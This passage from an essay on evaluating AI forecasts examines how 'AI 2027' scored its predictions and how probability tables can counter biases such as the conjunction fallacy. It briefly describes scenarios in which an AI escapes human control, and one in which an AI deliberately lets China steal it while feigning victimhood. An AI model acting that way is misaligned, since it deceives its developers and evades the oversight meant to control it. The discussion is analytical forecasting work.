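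They also judged that most of their qualitative predictions were on pace. In the story, companies advertise AI agents that can order a burrito on DoorDash. They counted this prediction as correct because OpenAI advertised an agent by showing it book a trip on Expedia. They were right to do so, since nothing later in the story depends on the burrito. But they were scoring their own predictions, and they admit that some of the statements they checked were already true when they published, so counting those can improve the score without showing any skill.

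Outsiders have reached broadly similar verdicts. A tracker run by someone in Hamburg with no connection to the team follows 53 predictions from the story. In 2026 it listed 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead of schedule, 10 as on track, 4 as behind, 13 as starting to show some evidence and 9 as not yet testable. The 27 predictions in the first three groups were doing well. They make up 51% of all the predictions, but 87% of the 31 that had a clear verdict, so people can praise or criticise the story by choosing which percentage to quote.

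FutureSearch's forecasters had expected superhuman coders later than the team did, and they recall that the scenario felt far-fetched in 2025. A year later, they thought many of its specific predictions were "scarily close" to reality.

The estimated pace rose during 2026. The team put it at about 75% in a note added to the February post in July, and at 70–90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August. Some of that rise may come from a change in what the team measured, because in August they dropped their predictions about benchmark scores in mid-2025, which had done badly, as well as those about computing power in late 2025, which had done better. Newer evidence also supports a higher figure. As Todd notes, the story's leading company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion.

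A single figure for pace hides a lot of variation. In the story, China's government gathers its AI companies into one national effort in mid-2026, but the team found no sign of this. An AI that could find thousands of unknown software flaws by itself, however, arrived about a year early. How much AI speeds up research matters more to the plot than revenue or benchmark scores. In February 2026, it was one of the measures furthest behind the story, but by November, METR's study of Anthropic implied that it was five months ahead.

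Scorecards also tend to leave out the claims that are hardest to check. *Situational Awareness: A Two Year Scorecard*, which grades a different AI forecast, points out that the most concrete predictions are the easiest to grade. Any scorecard will therefore favour numbers over strategic claims, even though the strategic claims may matter more. Someone grading "AI 2027" can look up a company's revenue but cannot yet check whether a future AI will want power.

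### What early success says about the ending

The two endings of "AI 2027" share every event up to the committee's vote in the autumn of 2027. Even if all of those events happened, they wouldn't be evidence for the ending in which almost everyone dies over the one in which people stay in control.

When a scenario's early predictions come true, both of its endings can become more likely relative to futures in which AI never becomes so powerful. The size of the increase depends on whether people with other views expected the same events. Suppose a reader gives a 10% chance to an "explosive" view, on which AI will soon automate AI research and rapidly become superhuman. He puts the chance of catastrophe at 30% if that view is right and 1% if it is wrong. The table shows how two pieces of evidence would separately change his estimates. All the numbers are invented.

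| Evidence | Chance of seeing it if the view is right | Chance if it is wrong | New belief in the view | New chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | 10% | 3.9% |
| AI companies' revenue grows as in the story | 80% | 60% | 13% | 4.7% |
| AI greatly speeds up AI research in 2026 | 50% | 10% | 36% | 11.4% |

Fast revenue growth barely changes his mind, because he would have expected it anyway if AI were merely a very useful product. Faster research changes it a lot. Neither affects the 30%, which depends on whether people can control a superhuman AI's goals. For that, he would need evidence such as how often companies find and fix hidden goals in their current systems.

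Lifland and Kokotajlo use their score for the more modest purpose of adjusting their dates. They write down a detailed course of events, wait, and check whether the world is roughly following it and how fast. In their story, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence in a year. At a steady 65% of the story's pace, that period would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The method is a reasonable way to estimate when the later events would happen, but it assumes that they will happen.

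### Writing down the outcome first

Before reading a scenario, readers can write down how likely they think its outcome is by any route. This won't prevent the conjunction fallacy, since most students in the health survey committed it even though they had first estimated how common heart attacks were.

A reader who writes down his estimate of catastrophe before reading a scenario can see whether the story has changed his mind. If his estimate rises from 3% to 12%, he should be able to name what he has learned, such as that an AI might do better by staying inside its company than by escaping. If he can name only a scene that frightened him, he should go back to something near 3%. The habit backfires if he clings to the first number out of pride, because a person who had never thought about the subject had no good reason for 3% either.

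### Estimating parts and counting futures

Asking students to estimate each part separately worked well in the health survey, as did asking them to count men instead of giving percentages. The first prompt alone brought untrained students close to the 28% error rate that Tversky and Kahneman found among advanced Stanford students who had taken statistics.

A reader can apply the second prompt to a scenario by imagining 10,000 futures and asking both how many include the outcome and how many reach it in the way described. The reader needs both questions because, in the joint experiments by Kahneman and Hertwig, people who saw only one description often overestimated it even though they were counting. Imagining the futures also adds no new information. Someone can count the actual men in a survey, but a forecaster who puts catastrophe in 1,000 of 10,000 imagined futures has only restated her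 10% estimate.

Estimating the parts of a long story separately can make the outcome seem too unlikely, especially if the list leaves out other routes to it. This error is called the multiple-stage fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman describe how sports fans avoid it without trying. A fan might break the event into parts but still include a second route, reasoning that their team will reach the playoffs if it beats team B, or if team B loses to both C and D.

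### Rival stories and good endings

A second story can stop readers from treating the first as the only possible future. Lifland gives two main reasons why "AI 2027" has two endings. The team wanted to work out what success would look like, and they worried that a single ending would make them seem more confident than they were.

They also tried to write a better ending, in which people have much longer than a few months to make AI safe, but gave up because they couldn't find believable politics that would allow such a long delay. Lifland considers this a valuable discovery, and it may have revealed a real obstacle. But people in the imaginary disease experiment judged an illness less likely after struggling to picture it, which is a reason for caution here. Diplomats might still be able to negotiate an international agreement that five forecasters couldn't write convincingly.

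In 2026 the team published "AI 2040: Plan A", a scenario of what they think should happen. Lifland said when describing the plan for it that it would show the American government acting as the team hopes. Such a scenario can show what a good outcome requires, but it isn't a forecast that governments will do those things.

Rival scenarios are most useful when other people write them, because one team tends to repeat its own assumptions. The AI Futures Project offered thousands of dollars in prizes for alternatives to "AI 2027", but Lifland was disappointed by how few good ones appeared. He does mention one by Steven Veld, who was working with the team as a trainee. In Veld's scenario, several companies are close together instead of OpenBrain being in front, and an AI deliberately lets China steal it while pretending to be a victim. Changing the assumption about OpenBrain's lead produced a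 route that "AI 2027" doesn't contain.

Writing many scenarios can also make each one seem too likely. After Tetlock's experts explored possible futures in detail, they gave them probabilities that added up to more than one. A reader who finishes five good scenarios may think all five are likely.

### Making the branches add up

The remedy for that is to divide the future into scenarios that exclude one another and give each a probability. The forecaster who puts catastrophe at 10% might write this, with every row referring to the years up to 2050:

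| What happens by 2050 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Nobody builds AI capable of a catastrophe | 25% |
| Somebody does, and people avoid serious disasters | 45% |
| AI does great harm, but people recover | 15% |
| AI escapes human control and causes a catastrophe | 5% |
| AI causes a catastrophe in some other way | 5% |
| Anything that doesn't fit the rows above | 5% |

The rows add up to 100%, and the two catastrophes add up to her 10%. If she then writes a gripping story about an escaped AI and wants to raise the fourth row to 15%, she has to take 10 points from other rows and say which ones. She might decide that she had overrated people's ability to recover, a claim others can dispute. Without the table, she could raise that one number without noticing that others had to fall.

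If her rows add up to more than 100%, scaling them down may not reveal what she really believes. The statistician Dennis Lindley thought that inside every incoherent person there was a coherent one trying to get out. Tversky and Kahneman suspected instead that the incoherence is "more than skin deep".

The same approach works at a fork in a story. If an author gives two endings without numbers, some readers will assume the odds are even, so she should state how likely she considers each one, given that events have reached the fork. Readers also need to know how likely events were to reach the fork. An ending with a 70% chance at the fork has only a 7% chance overall if the story had a 10% chance of reaching it.

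Listing many small probabilities can make their total seem smaller, as it did with the seven kinds of flea, so an author should give probabilities only for the main branches.
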